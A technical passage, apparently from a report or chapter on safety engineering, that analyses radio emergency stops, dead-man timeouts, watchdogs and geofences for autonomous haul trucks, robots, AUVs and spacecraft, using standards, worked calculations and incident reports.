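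The battery, antenna and radio chip don't need duplicates, because if one of them fails and silences the link, the machine stops automatically. A more dangerous fault is one that leaves the handset sending neutral frames while somebody is pressing the stop button, because the receiver still gets a normal signal. The designer therefore has to include the second channel in the handset too, for example with two sets of contacts behind the button and two processors that compare readings. If the handset detects a fault that could disable a safety function, the IEC requires it to stop transmitting.

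These are minimum levels. By IFA's criteria, a haul truck probably needs at least PL d.

### How many bad messages may get through

Noise can flip bits in a frame, and now and then the damage will happen to satisfy the error check. The receiver then accepts a message that nobody sent. IEC limits how often this may happen with a formula that appears in both editions:

Λ = R × ν × b

Here R is the probability that a frame arrives with an undetected error, ν is the largest number of safety-related messages sent per hour, and b is the largest number of receivers. Λ is the number of undetected errors per hour, which must stay below 1% of the dangerous failure rate allowed for the whole stop function. The manufacturer has to assume that the radio channel flips one bit in a thousand unless it can prove a lower rate.

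Take a handset that sends 10 messages a second to one truck, with an allowed failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour for the stop. That makes 36,000 messages an hour, and the 1% share is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Dividing one by the other gives

R < 10⁻⁸ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹³.

IEC also sets a general limit for all frames, including those unrelated to safety. One way to meet it is to keep R below 10⁻⁸. For this handset, a link that only just met the general limit would let through 36,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ undetected errors an hour. A truck running 6,000 hours a year would therefore accept about two bad messages a year. That rate is tolerable for a horn, but it is 36,000 times the limit for a stop.

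A longer error detection code closes the gap cheaply. A code of r bits misses roughly one damaged frame in 2ʳ, and a reasonably good one always catches damage to three bits or fewer. As an approximation,

R ≈ 2⁻ʳ × P(at least 4 flipped bits).

Suppose the address and command take up 8 bytes. With a 16-bit code, the frame is 80 bits long. About one frame in 13 will arrive damaged, but only about 1.5 in a million will have four or more flipped bits, so R is around 2 × 10⁻¹¹. This is well within the general limit but about 80 times too high for the safety limit. A 32-bit code adds only two bytes, making the frame 96 bits long, and reduces R to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, nearly 400 times below the safety limit.

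The margin shrinks if the same button stops a whole fleet. With 100 trucks receiving the signal, R must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the 32-bit code meets that limit by a factor of only four.

The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because most undetected errors would do no harm. If noise turned a stop command into a neutral frame, for example, the handset would send the stop again a tenth of a second later. But the formula assumes that bits flip independently, and real interference often comes in bursts. It also covers only errors that arise during transmission. If a software fault puts the wrong command into an otherwise perfect frame, the frame will pass the error check however long the check code is.

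### An 83-euro stop for a rescue robot

In *Athena*, Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe a remote stop they built for a 50-kilogram tracked rescue robot. The parts cost about 83 euros. The handset has a twist-to-release button, a second that clears the stop, and a third that halts the robot without cutting its power.

The handset transmits over Bluetooth Low Energy, ESP-NOW and LoRa at once. ESP-NOW links small Wi-Fi chips directly, and LoRa is a slow protocol designed for long range. Bluetooth and ESP-NOW send 20 messages a second in both directions, while LoRa sends about nine a second in one direction through a separate radio module. Because Bluetooth and ESP-NOW share a chip and a frequency band, the robot has two radio paths in practice. If no message arrives over either path for 300 milliseconds, the robot cuts the power to its motors.

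The power circuit follows the de-energise-to-stop principle. The receiver must hold a pin at a high voltage for the motors to run, so a dead or disconnected receiver stops them. Buttons on the robot's arm are also wired to stop the motors, even if the microcontroller has crashed.

The researchers switched the stop on and off 1,000 times in each of five scenarios and measured the delay:

| Scenario | Mean delay | Longest delay | Travel at top speed during the longest delay |
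|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ms | 29 ms | 4 cm |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ms | 113 ms | 17 cm |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ms | 62 ms | 9 cm |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ms | 128 ms | 19 cm |
| LoRa alone, clear view, 12 m | 249 ms | 268 ms | 40 cm |

The last column is calculated for the robot's top speed of 1.5 metres per second and excludes the distance the robot needs to stop. The stone wall quadrupled the mean delay, but even the longest delay with the wall was shorter than most people's reaction time.

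Fabian and colleagues timed how long the power took to come back on after someone lifted the stop, not how long it took to go off. They had good reason to, because the voltage takes a while to drain after a cut, and the 300-millisecond timeout could have triggered and confused the result. A "stop" message should take as long to arrive as a "run" message, so the radio delays are probably right. But the measurements don't show how quickly the motors lose power or test the timeout, which matters most once the robot is out of contact.

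In a rough worst case for LoRa alone, every message sent after the operator presses stop is lost. The last "run" message may arrive a quarter of a second after the press, and the robot then waits another 0.3 seconds. It could travel about 80 centimetres before the power goes off, twice the distance in the table.

The short range is a bigger limitation. Fabian and colleagues put it at about 20 metres with obstructions and over 70 metres without, less than commercial systems offer. They intended the stop for experiments, where an operator is usually in the same room or just outside. In a collapsed building, the robot would soon leave the handset's range and halt.

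*AutoRally* (Goldfain, Drews and colleagues, 2018) describes a second research vehicle, a self-driving model truck without room for a full emergency stop. Each of the six trucks in the fleet is a metre long and can reach 90 km/h. A relay on each truck disconnects the throttle signal if the operator's transmitter stops sending or the truck loses power. The operator can take over the steering and brakes with the same transmitter. There is also a software stop, sent five times a second over another radio, that halts every truck in range at the press of one button.

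The relay and the manual takeover share one radio link that bypasses the truck's main computer, so the operator can still cut the throttle if the computer crashes. The software stop uses other links. As Goldfain and colleagues describe the system, this stop acts on the last message received from each source, so losing contact alone wouldn't trigger it. They acknowledge that the trucks have no true emergency stop that disconnects power from the motor, steering and brakes, because the equipment would be too large, expensive and power-hungry. A truck that loses its throttle signal at 90 km/h initially covers 25 metres every second, and the operator can't brake it if the radio has failed.

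### Why the radio button can't be the only one

A note in the draft, citing the standard for machines' electrical equipment, rules out a radio button as the only way to start an emergency stop. Hoist Magazine, a lifting industry trade publication, explains the problem with using the button on a crane's radio controller. The controllers are portable and run on batteries, so the button does nothing if someone carries the controller out of range or lets the battery go flat. The better controllers are otherwise reliable enough, and manufacturers would save money if the button could count as the emergency stop.

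The button is still needed even though the machine stops automatically when the handset is out of range. IEC doesn't require the automatic stop to operate when a mechanic has switched the machine to its own control panel. The person in danger may also be standing next to the machine while the handset is in somebody else's pocket. And the electronics can fail, as they did in 2019, when the radio kill switch for an Airspeeder racing-drone prototype had no effect.

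A wired button on a haul truck protects a mechanic working on the parked truck, but no one can reach it while the truck is coming down a ramp at 30 km/h. The rule makes most sense for cranes and factory machines, where people can get to a fixed button. At a remote site, the radio and its automatic stop have to protect anyone who can't reach a button, which is a good reason to build them to more than the minimum level.

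The general standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, sets further conditions that are harder to meet by radio. The stop must stay in force until a person resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. The latching button and the neutral-frame rule meet these requirements fairly well. The stop must also not interfere with other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. A truck with an engine fire must therefore keep its extinguishing system powered after the stop outputs switch off, as well as any brake that needs power to work.

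ISO also asks designers to make clear which machines a button stops, which it calls the button's span of control. Each button should normally stop a whole machine. It can stop a group, but people must be able to tell which machines are in the group, and the designer must consider what they can see from where they stand. In a factory, the button's position usually shows which machines it stops, but a handset can be anywhere, so it needs a label or a display. Stopping every truck in the mine is the safest choice for a supervisor who can't tell which one is about to hit the crew, but it may also halt a truck in the path of an ordinary vehicle that has no link to the system. ISO allows narrower groups where a wider stop would create new hazards.

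Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop supplements other safeguards and cannot replace them, so a good radio handset doesn't justify leaving out obstacle sensors. The standard also exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. An AUV 50 kilometres under an ice shelf would fit that description. The standard has been under periodic review since October 2025, so these provisions may change.

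### Jamming and replay

This section has so far considered only noise, but a person with a transmitter can do more harm. The 2017 edition deals mainly with accidents, such as a dropped handset or a wrong address, and requires protection against unauthorised use, such as a key switch or an access code, only where the application needs it. The draft makes that protection compulsory and adds a clause on cybersecurity. It also grades systems by how well they resist jamming and the recording and replaying of messages, and by how hard it is for an outsider to identify and track their signals.

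A jammer transmits noise on the handset's frequency. It has an advantage if it is closer to the machine, because over open ground the strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance. The signal from a jammer 50 metres from a truck arrives 100 times stronger than the signal from an equally powerful handset 500 metres away. Hopping between frequencies forces the attacker to cover more of the spectrum, as does adding a second radio path on another band, but neither prevents a determined attacker from blocking the link.

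A truck with a passive stop then halts, which protects bystanders from that truck but costs the operator money. At the 500 dollars assumed earlier for each needless stop, someone who jams 100 trucks for a few seconds costs the mine 50,000 dollars, and can do it again as soon as staff have restarted the trucks. The larger danger is that the mine responds by disabling the passive stop. A jammer could then prevent anyone from stopping a moving truck by radio.

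Replay, in which an attacker records genuine messages and transmits them later, is more dangerous because it can defeat the passive stop. The recording has the right address and a correct error code, so it meets IEC's definition of a valid signal. An attacker who overpowers the handset's signal and plays back neutral frames can keep the truck running while the supervisor presses the stop button. The neutral-frame rule doesn't prevent an unwanted start either, since the attacker can play back a neutral frame and then a movement command.

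The usual defence is for the handset to number each message and add an authentication code calculated from the message and a secret key. The receiver rejects any number that isn't higher than the last one it accepted, and the code stops an attacker from putting a new number on an old message. An error detection code wouldn't prevent this because anybody can calculate one. An attacker making 1,000 random guesses a second would need about 50 days on average to guess a 32-bit authentication code, and over 500 million years to guess a 64-bit one.

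Numbering doesn't catch messages that arrive late but in order. Suppose an attacker blocks the direct signal and passes each message on, stretching the gaps between them from 100 to 105 milliseconds. No gap is long enough to trigger the automatic stop, and every number is higher than the last. But after ten minutes the truck is acting on messages that are nearly half a minute old, and a stop command will take just as long to reach it. To catch this, the receiver needs either a clock synchronized with the handset's or a two-way link over which it can send a random number and check that a reply containing it comes back promptly.

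Each extra check can cause the receiver to reject a genuine message, for instance when a handset loses its message count after a battery change. For a truck, there is a case for letting stop commands through with fewer checks than other commands. Anyone who can fake a stop can usually also jam the link, which stops the truck too, so strict checks on stop commands add little security, and someone may die if they reject a real one. Commands that start or continue movement need the strict checks, and so do the neutral frames that keep the truck running. The argument fails for a drone whose stop command cuts its motors, because a forged stop would drop it on anyone underneath, whereas jamming would only make it hover and then land.

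## Setting the dead-man timer

Even with a good radio, somebody has to decide how long the machine may go without a valid signal before the dead-man timer triggers its lost-contact behaviour. A short limit makes the machine halt whenever the signal drops out briefly, but a long one lets it travel far while nobody can stop it.

### Heartbeats, timers and watchdogs

A heartbeat signal usually resets the timer. In *Constellation* (2026), which describes a control system for laboratory experiments, each heartbeat carries the sender's current state and the time until the next heartbeat is due. The receiver can therefore adjust how long it waits if the sender changes how often it sends them. The sender also transmits an extra heartbeat as soon as its state changes.

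Heartbeats generated by a computer in the control room don't show that anyone is paying attention, because they keep resetting the truck's timer even when the operator is asleep. Sending them only while the operator holds down a lever would fix that, but one person can't hold down a lever for each of 100 trucks.

Heartbeats can also arrive regularly but late, because of either a congested network or an attacker. A plain timer doesn't detect this delay because it checks only the time since the last message arrived. *Sharing the Load* (2025) describes cargo rovers that drive in convoy and exchange time-stamped heartbeats. The rovers stop if no heartbeat has arrived for 200 milliseconds or if one took more than 200 milliseconds to arrive.

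A watchdog deals with a different fault, a hang in the machine's own computer. The spacecraft in *Learning in Orbit* (2026) has a watchdog that restarts the flight computer if the lowest-priority task goes more than 10 seconds without resetting the watchdog. That task runs only when higher-priority tasks leave the processor free, so if one of them hangs and blocks the processor, the resets stop. If the highest-priority task did the resetting, it could continue while every task below it was stuck.

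A watchdog doesn't trip in a radio shadow, because the truck's computer is still running normally. Neither the watchdog nor the dead-man timer detects a truck that has a good link and a working computer but is driving to the wrong place, so a person or an independent sensor has to catch that. If the dead-man timer is only software on the main computer, it stops counting when that computer hangs.

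### Machines that kept their last command

Where the timer runs matters as much as how long it is set for. Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, describe two wheeled rubbish bins that they drove around New York squares by remote control while passers-by assumed the bins were driving themselves. A robot was supposed to move only while its hidden operator held down a button. In early tests, a robot could leave radio range just before the stop command reached it. The controller on the motor board then kept the wheels turning on the last command it had received, and the researchers could not stop the robot remotely.

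Letting go of the button sent a stop message that had to cross the radio link, so it was an active stop, even though it felt passive to the operator. Bu and colleagues fixed this with a timer on the motor board that shuts down the motors after one second without a signal, whatever the last command was. The operator's equipment has to keep transmitting, even if it only sends a command for zero speed. They call the timer a watchdog, but the operator's signals reset it, so it works as a dead-man timer. Because those signals pass through the robot's main computer on their way to the motors, the timer should also stop the robot if that computer crashes.

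A stored command can also restart a machine that has stopped correctly. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2025), from Western Australia's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes two driverless haul trucks that stopped in May 2021 when a communications trailer failed and network coverage shrank. Two operators went out to recover the trucks manually, and the trucks drove forward as the operators were trying to board. According to AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks*, a safety bubble around vehicles that had lost contact was holding the trucks in place. When staff deactivated the last of those vehicles, the bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed their last command. When the timer expires, it should therefore cancel the stored command, not just suspend it.

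### How many messages can go missing

Suppose the mine's network sends the truck 10 heartbeats a second and loses 10% of them, each independently of the others. If the truck stops after k missed messages in a row, the expected number of nuisance stops in an hour of driving is

36,000 × 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ.

There are 36,000 messages in an hour, and 0.1ᵏ is the chance that a given k messages in a row all go missing. The factor of 0.9 is the chance that the message before them arrived, so each run of losses counts only once. Stopping after three missed messages gives about 32 nuisance stops an hour, stopping after five gives about one every three hours, and stopping after ten gives one in 35 years of continuous driving. Waiting for one more missed message cuts the number of nuisance stops tenfold and adds a tenth of a second to the delay, so waiting for one second seems to solve the problem.

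Radio losses come in bursts. A truck that misses a message because it is behind a wall of rock will still be behind it a tenth of a second later. On mobile networks, bursts can last hundreds of milliseconds when the signal fades, the network is congested or the device switches masts, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026), a paper on remote surgery.

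Even equipment that stays in one place loses messages in clusters. In *Experimental Evaluation of Seamless Redundancy Applied to Industrial Wi-Fi Networks*, Cena, Scanzio and Valenzano (2022) sent a message every 100 milliseconds across a laboratory surrounded by other networks, using a type of message that Wi-Fi doesn't resend. In one day-long weekday trial, one channel lost 0.5% of its 864,000 messages, with 23 runs of three or more losses in a row. If the losses had been independent, only about one such day in nine would have had even one run that long.

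The Gilbert–Elliott model is a simple way to represent bursts. The link switches at random between a good state, in which every message arrives, and a bad state, in which none do. Let p be the chance of going from good to bad at each message and r the chance of going back. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) gives the loss rate L and the mean burst length B as

L = p / (p + r) and B = 1 / r.

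From these, the number of runs of at least k losses in an hour works out as

36,000 × (L / B) × (1 − 1/B)ᵏ⁻¹.

When the same 10% loss comes in bursts averaging five messages, the one-second timer now trips 97 times an hour. The average loss rate is therefore a poor guide to how a timer will behave.

This mistake is also easy to make in testing. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* describes a network emulator whose earlier versions passed on only the first of the two parameters and so produced independent losses. An engineer who tested a timer on such a tool would get a far too favourable result.

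### What waiting costs in metres

The danger might begin just after the last message gets through, so the truck has to be able to stop safely even after running for the whole timeout. Its stopping distance is

D = v × (T + t) + v² / 2a,

where v is the speed, T the timeout, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes 64 metres, and a brake delay of half a second adds 7. A one-second timeout brings the total to 85 metres, and a three-second timeout brings it to 113.

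| Missed messages | Timeout | Nuisance stops an hour, independent losses | Nuisance stops an hour, bursts averaging five | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 32 | 461 | 75 m |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.3 | 295 | 78 m |
| 10 | 1 s | almost none | 97 | 85 m |
| 30 | 3 s | almost none | 1.1 | 113 m |

IEC's half-second limit for radio handsets matches the second row. The Athena rescue robot's 300-millisecond cut-off allows about six missed messages, because its handset sends them twice as often. Ding and colleagues have not yet measured how often their humanoid robot's timer would trip needlessly.

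The safest way to choose a timeout is to start with the distance available. If the mine keeps everyone at least 100 metres ahead of a moving truck, rearranging the formula gives a maximum timeout of 2.1 seconds at 50 km/h and 8.7 seconds at 30 km/h. *Sharing the Load* similarly suggests basing the limit for rovers on their worst-case constraints. Two rovers carrying one load have little room for error, but they are close together, so their link should be reliable. Rovers driving separately are further apart but can tolerate longer gaps in communication.

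If the maximum timeout still gives too many nuisance stops, the mine can slow the trucks down or improve the network. A truck at 30 km/h with a three-second timeout stops in 52 metres, while a truck at 50 km/h needs 71 metres even with no timeout. But a slower truck spends longer in each radio shadow. It crosses a 30-metre shadow in 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h and in 11 seconds at 10 km/h. A truck that slows to 10 km/h as soon as it loses the signal therefore needs a longer timeout before the full stop, or nearly every shadow will halt it. The longer timeout is acceptable because, even after an 11-second wait, the truck would stop within 35 metres.

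To estimate how such interruptions affect a mine's output, Pettersson and Raschperger's *Real life simulations in target environment* (2024) simulated ten hours of work by six driverless underground loaders, using logs and stoppage statistics from real autonomous mines. Network stops averaging 96 seconds an hour reduced output by 408 tonnes from a baseline of 15,349, or 2.7%, the same as the share of time lost. The simulated stops came at regular intervals and had a fixed length. Irregular stops could cause more queues and reduce output further. At 97 stops an hour, the mine would be unworkable, because if each stop lasted a minute, a truck would stand still for more than an hour and a half for every hour it drove.

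### Shortening the gaps

Sending every message over two separate channels removes many of the long gaps. Cena and colleagues also ran a six-day trial in a factory with welding robots, this time with messages that Wi-Fi resends if they fail. On one channel, a message arrived 2.9 seconds late, probably because the equipment had briefly lost its connection. That delay would very likely have tripped a one-second timer. But each message was also sent on a second channel, and the first copy to arrive was never more than 62 milliseconds late. With both channels, even a 300-millisecond timer would probably not have tripped during the six days.

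Sending two copies of a message over the same channel works less well when losses come in bursts, because a burst tends to destroy both. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) shows this in a simulation of cooperating robots. With 80% of messages lost, robots that sent duplicates completed 21.9% of their waypoints when losses were independent and 17.5% when they came in bursts. They still did better than robots that sent no duplicates.

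On a farm, the second channel might be another mobile operator's network. For *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications* (2026), Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues drove a vehicle connected to two commercial 5G networks through urban, suburban and rural areas. In the countryside, the two networks' problems partly coincided, so a second subscription adds less protection than an independent second link would. They also found that signal strength alone doesn't predict delay or reliability, which makes a coverage map a poor basis for setting a timer. Driving the actual routes and recording the gaps between heartbeats, including on some bad days, is a better one.

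### Moving safely during silence

A machine can sometimes safely keep following its last command if that command has an expiry time. *Safe Open-Loop Strategies for Handling Intermittent Communications in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mayya and Egerstedt, 2017) presents a method developed for a test facility at Georgia Tech, where a central computer steers small wheeled robots. The robots had been stopping whenever commands failed to arrive, which made their movement jerky and disrupted the experiments.

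With their method, the computer sends each robot a velocity and a "safe time horizon", the time for which the robot may keep following that velocity if it receives nothing more. The computer calculates the horizon in three steps:

1. It works out the path that the robot would follow in silence, which is a straight line or an arc of a circle.
2. For each nearby robot, it works out the reachable set, meaning every position the robot could get to in a given time at its top speed and turning rate. This set grows as time passes.
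3. It finds the moment when the silent robot's path would first enter one of the growing sets. The horizon ends there, or at a fixed maximum if that comes sooner.

The reachable sets have an awkward shape, so Mayya and Egerstedt enclose each one in an ellipse. This makes the check faster and can only shorten the horizon.

Under their theorem, a robot that stops receiving commands won't collide with any other robot before its last horizon runs out, whatever the others do. The robot stops when the horizon ends, and the computer steers the others around it. In one test with four real robots, a robot that lost contact kept going for five seconds and then stopped. Another regained contact before its horizon ended and didn't have to stop.

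The guarantee holds only if the computer knows where every robot is, no robot exceeds the assumed speed limits, and the silent robot follows its last command exactly. The theorem covers other robots but not walls or other fixed obstacles in the silent robot's path. It also doesn't cover a person on foot, unless the system tracks people and treats them as robots with a maximum walking speed.

The biggest obstacle to applying the model to haul trucks is that robots in the model stop instantly. Two trucks 200 metres apart, each capable of 50 km/h, would take 7.2 seconds to meet head-on, but a truck needs nearly 10 seconds to stop from that speed. In that time it covers 71 metres and the other truck could cover 136, a total of 207 metres, which is more than the distance between them. The safe horizon is therefore zero, and the silent truck would have to brake at once.

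*Coordinating Large-Scale Robot Networks with Motion and Communication Uncertainties for Logistics Applications* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different rule for warehouses, where a central planner gives each robot a route made up of short steps. A robot that loses contact follows its existing route for K more steps, or until it reaches the edge of its sector of the warehouse, and then stops. Meanwhile, the planner closes the area that the robot could reach in K steps and orders any other robots inside to halt. The method also relies on each robot's own sensors to prevent collisions.

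They simulated 1,008 robots with K set to 3, and traffic kept flowing despite the failures. But only one robot lost contact at each time step, and between 10% and 30% of the silent robots recovered per step, so on average no more than about ten were silent at once. The K-step rule works only if the other robots receive the order to halt. If one failed transmitter silences a whole sector, as the trailer in Western Australia silenced several vehicles, nobody can clear the area, and the onboard sensors are the only protection left.

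Both methods rely on the robot to stop following an old command. A time stamp on the command may not be enough. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), each command carries its creation time and a validity period, and a robot discards any command that arrives too late. The robot makes this check on receipt, which keeps a stale command from starting, but ending a command that is already running still takes a timer close to the motors.

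Another approach is to repeat a warning often enough that at least one copy is likely to get through. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) describes robots that broadcast the areas they could reach but receive only about 60% of one another's messages. The designers chose how often to send the messages, and how far ahead to look, to give a 99% chance of detecting a possible collision. If losses are independent, five messages are enough, because the chance of losing all five is about 1%. That chance would be higher if losses came in bursts.

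### Timers that run for hours or weeks

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 limits one such timer to an hour. It forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within that time after whoever laid them loses control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, much as a machine should stop when a wire breaks. A mine is an easy case because it is safe when inert and nobody depends on it to keep working.

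An underwater glider, an AUV that moves by changing its buoyancy, is designed to spend hours at a time out of contact. According to Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum Glider Operations Manual* (2010), the Slocum glider has a hardware timer with a factory setting of 18 hours. A satellite position fix or an operator's keystroke resets the timer, since either shows that the glider has reached the surface. If the timer runs out, it switches on an air pump and a satellite transmitter, and burns through a wire to release a weight so that the glider floats up. In 18 hours at its usual speed of 0.4 metres per second, the glider can travel about 26 kilometres.

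This timer protects against losing the vehicle, the main danger for a 50-kilogram machine moving at less than walking pace. It doesn't show that anyone on shore is in control, because a position fix is enough to reset it. A glider that surfaced on schedule but didn't respond to commands would never drop its weight.

Releasing the weight also leaves the glider unable to dive again, so it drifts until somebody collects it. *Drop weight*, a page from the low-cost glider project Open Source Glider, notes that another model, the Seaglider, has no such weight. Its author believes this is because the University of Washington uses Seagliders in places as remote as the Southern Ocean, where collecting one after a mistaken release would cost more than replacing it. On other machines, a timer's final action has to be safe for as long as the machine may be left alone. In 2018, a BHP ore train ran away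 after a 60-minute timer released its brakes.

Spacecraft have command-loss timers, which act when no command has arrived from Earth for a set period. The small satellite in *On-orbit No-contact Anomaly Debug Procedure for the CuPID Cubesat* (2023) rebooted after every 12 hours without a command and reset its radio every 6 hours. When engineers couldn't make contact with it, they realised that both periods were whole multiples of its 90-minute orbit, so the resets could keep coinciding with its passes over the ground station, leaving it switched off when they were trying to reach it. To test this and get more chances to make contact, they took a mobile ground station to Alaska. Periods that weren't whole multiples of the orbit would have avoided the risk.

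When the timer on a more distant spacecraft runs out, the fault may be in an antenna on Earth, but the spacecraft can't detect this. Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that the software assumes the spacecraft itself may be at fault and tries to restore reception. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory designs most automatic fault responses to stop eventually, so that a false alarm can't keep them running forever. The response to command loss instead repeats until a command arrives, because a spacecraft that stopped the response might never receive a command again.

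The two Voyager probes, launched in 1977, have one of the longest timers on record. *Voyager Interstellar Mission* (Matsumoto, 2016) gives its setting as six weeks. The team tries to send a reset every week, usually without booking antenna time to check that it arrived. A probe can therefore miss five resets in a row without the timer running out, about as many as a truck with a half-second timer can miss at 10 heartbeats a second. If either probe can no longer receive commands, a stored backup programme continues a reduced version of the mission. Engineers first installed it on Voyager 2 in 1978, after that probe's backup receiver failed, and by 2016 neither probe had needed it.

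## Limits of place, depth and energy that the machine enforces itself

A dead-man timer limits how long a machine can operate without contact, and a geofence, a boundary stored on the machine, limits where it can go. Operators can set similar limits on depth, speed, mission time and battery charge. All of these work without a communications link, but only if the machine's measurements are accurate. If its position estimate is wrong, it will enforce the geofence in the wrong place.

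### From a stored boundary to a stop

The operator draws the boundary on a map, or drives around the edge of the field while the machine records its position. The machine stores the result as a polygon and then repeats these steps several times a second:

1. It estimates its position, heading and speed, usually from satellite signals and motion sensors.
2. It works out how much ground it covers, including any implement. A 24-metre spray boom reaches 12 metres to either side of the tractor's centre line.
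3. It predicts where it would come to rest if it braked now.
4. If that point lies in a warning band just inside the boundary, it slows down or turns back, and alerts the operator if there is a link.
5. If that point reaches the boundary, it stops.

Marine autonomy software from MIT uses two polygons for the last two steps. A vehicle that leaves the "save" polygon changes course to return to it. If it crosses the "halt" polygon before completing the turn, it stops. The designer has to leave enough room between the two polygons for the turn. A vehicle with a turning radius of 15 metres heading straight out will go another 15 metres out before it starts to come back.

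### How wide the margin has to be

The machine has to start braking some distance inside the real boundary. This inner margin is

m = e + v × T + v² / 2a,

where e is the position error and the rest is the stopping distance from speed v at deceleration a, as for the dead-man timer. Here T covers the time taken to measure the position, detect the problem and apply the brakes.

A tractor moving at 10 km/h that takes half a second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second travels 1.4 metres before the brakes act and another 1.9 metres before it stops. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by about 3 metres, but corrections from a nearby reference station reduce the error to a few centimetres.

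Under water, an AUV navigates by dead reckoning, estimating its position from its measured speed and heading since its last known position. The error grows with the distance travelled, so an error of 0.5% reaches 100 metres after 20 kilometres. The table assumes that the AUV moves at 1.5 metres per second, takes 10 seconds to react and coasts for 10 metres.

| Machine | Position error | Travel before braking | Braking or coasting | Margin |
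|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor with corrections | 0.05 m | 1.4 m | 1.9 m | 3.4 m |
| Tractor without corrections | 3 m | 1.4 m | 1.9 m | 6.3 m |
| AUV after 20 km | 100 m | 15 m | 10 m | 125 m |
| AUV after 40 km | 200 m | 15 m | 10 m | 225 m |

On a square field of 25 hectares, a 3.4-metre margin all the way round takes up 2.7% of the land, and a 6.3-metre margin takes up 5%. Corrections usually arrive by radio or over a mobile network, so the tractor may need nearly twice the margin just when it loses contact with its operator. It should therefore slow down when the corrections stop. Rearranging the formula gives the highest safe speed when a distance d remains after allowing for position error:

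v = a × (√(T² + 2d/a) − T).

A speed limit that falls as the tractor approaches the boundary lets it work much nearer the edge than a single fixed margin would. The tractor can travel at 7.2 km/h when it is 2 metres from the boundary, and at 2.6 km/h when it is half a metre away.

Stopping faster would barely reduce the AUV's margin, because position error makes up most of it. If the vehicle surveys a box 1 kilometre wide, a 225-metre margin on each side leaves a strip of 550 metres. Surfacing for a satellite fix resets the error, but the vehicle cannot surface under ice. If the 0.5% error is a standard deviation, the vehicle will be more than 100 metres too far out in a given direction about one time in six. With a margin of three standard deviations, or 300 metres, the error would exceed the margin in that direction about one time in 740.

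### What defeats the boundary

Trees and pit walls can block satellite signals. A machine can carry on by dead reckoning for a short time, but it should stop before the growing error uses up its margin.

False signals are harder to deal with than lost ones, because the machine still appears to have a good position. Most civilian satellite signals carry no proof of who sent them, so an attacker with a transmitter can imitate them (spoofing). Motion sensors will expose a sudden jump in position, but an attacker could shift the false position by only 10 centimetres a second. On a tractor at 10 km/h, that creates a 3.6% mismatch between satellite speed and wheel speed, and tyres on soft soil often slip by more than that. After ten minutes, the tractor is 60 metres from its calculated position, and the geofence has in effect moved by the same amount. A wire buried along the field edge or a camera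 that recognises the hedge would catch this, because neither depends on satellites.

The stored map can also be wrong. An error of 0.001 degrees in a latitude moves a corner of the boundary by 111 metres. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* describes a control room that directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way didn't know the truck would turn. The truck followed its map correctly, and a geofence drawn from the same map would have allowed the turn.

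Even with the right map and position, a machine may not stay where it stops. The deceleration available on a downhill slope is roughly

a ≈ 9.8 × (μ − s),

where μ is the friction between tyre and road and s is the gradient. On a 10% ramp covered in packed snow, with μ at 0.3, a truck can slow by about 2 metres per second every second. On ice, with μ at 0.1, it can't slow down at all.

The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) records two such cases in one week of February. A driverless truck travelling up a ramp spun out, stopped and slid back about 45 metres until a windrow, a ridge of heaped earth, caught it. Another, empty and descending at 8 km/h, slid about 100 metres into a stationary truck. At the braking rate assumed earlier for haul trucks, it should have stopped in less than 2 metres once the brakes acted. The government also reports that,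 around the start of that month, another empty truck made an emergency stop at 54 km/h and left its lane, and three more slid into the oncoming lane. The entries don't give causes, but a margin calculated for a dry road clearly wouldn't have been enough. Trucks also slide outside winter. In June 2026, the government recorded two driverless trucks that spun 180 degrees on a ramp and came to rest in the opposite lane.

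At sea, a current can carry a machine past its limit, as a slope can on land. At 0.25 metres per second, it carries a stopped AUV 900 metres in an hour, far beyond the 125-metre margin. If the AUV's navigation still works, turning back under power is better than stopping.

### A collision inside the geofence

Two geofences surrounded the area where semi-autonomous bulldozers worked at Wilpinjong coal mine in Australia, and neither prevented a collision there in May 2019. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) explains that the outer geofence only raised an alarm when a vehicle with the right equipment crossed it. The inner one sent a stop command to any of these bulldozers that tried to leave.

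A 120-tonne excavator with a driver on board was working inside both boundaries, as the mine's procedures allowed. The driver thought the bulldozers had all moved to the other end. A windrow was supposed to separate the excavator from the bulldozers' working strips, but it had a gap. The excavator passed the end of the windrow and entered an active strip just as a bulldozer was reversing along it. The bulldozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and hit it several more times as the bulldozer kept driving toward its programmed coordinates. The bulldozer stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, when its control system detected that its tracks were slipping. The driver was unhurt.

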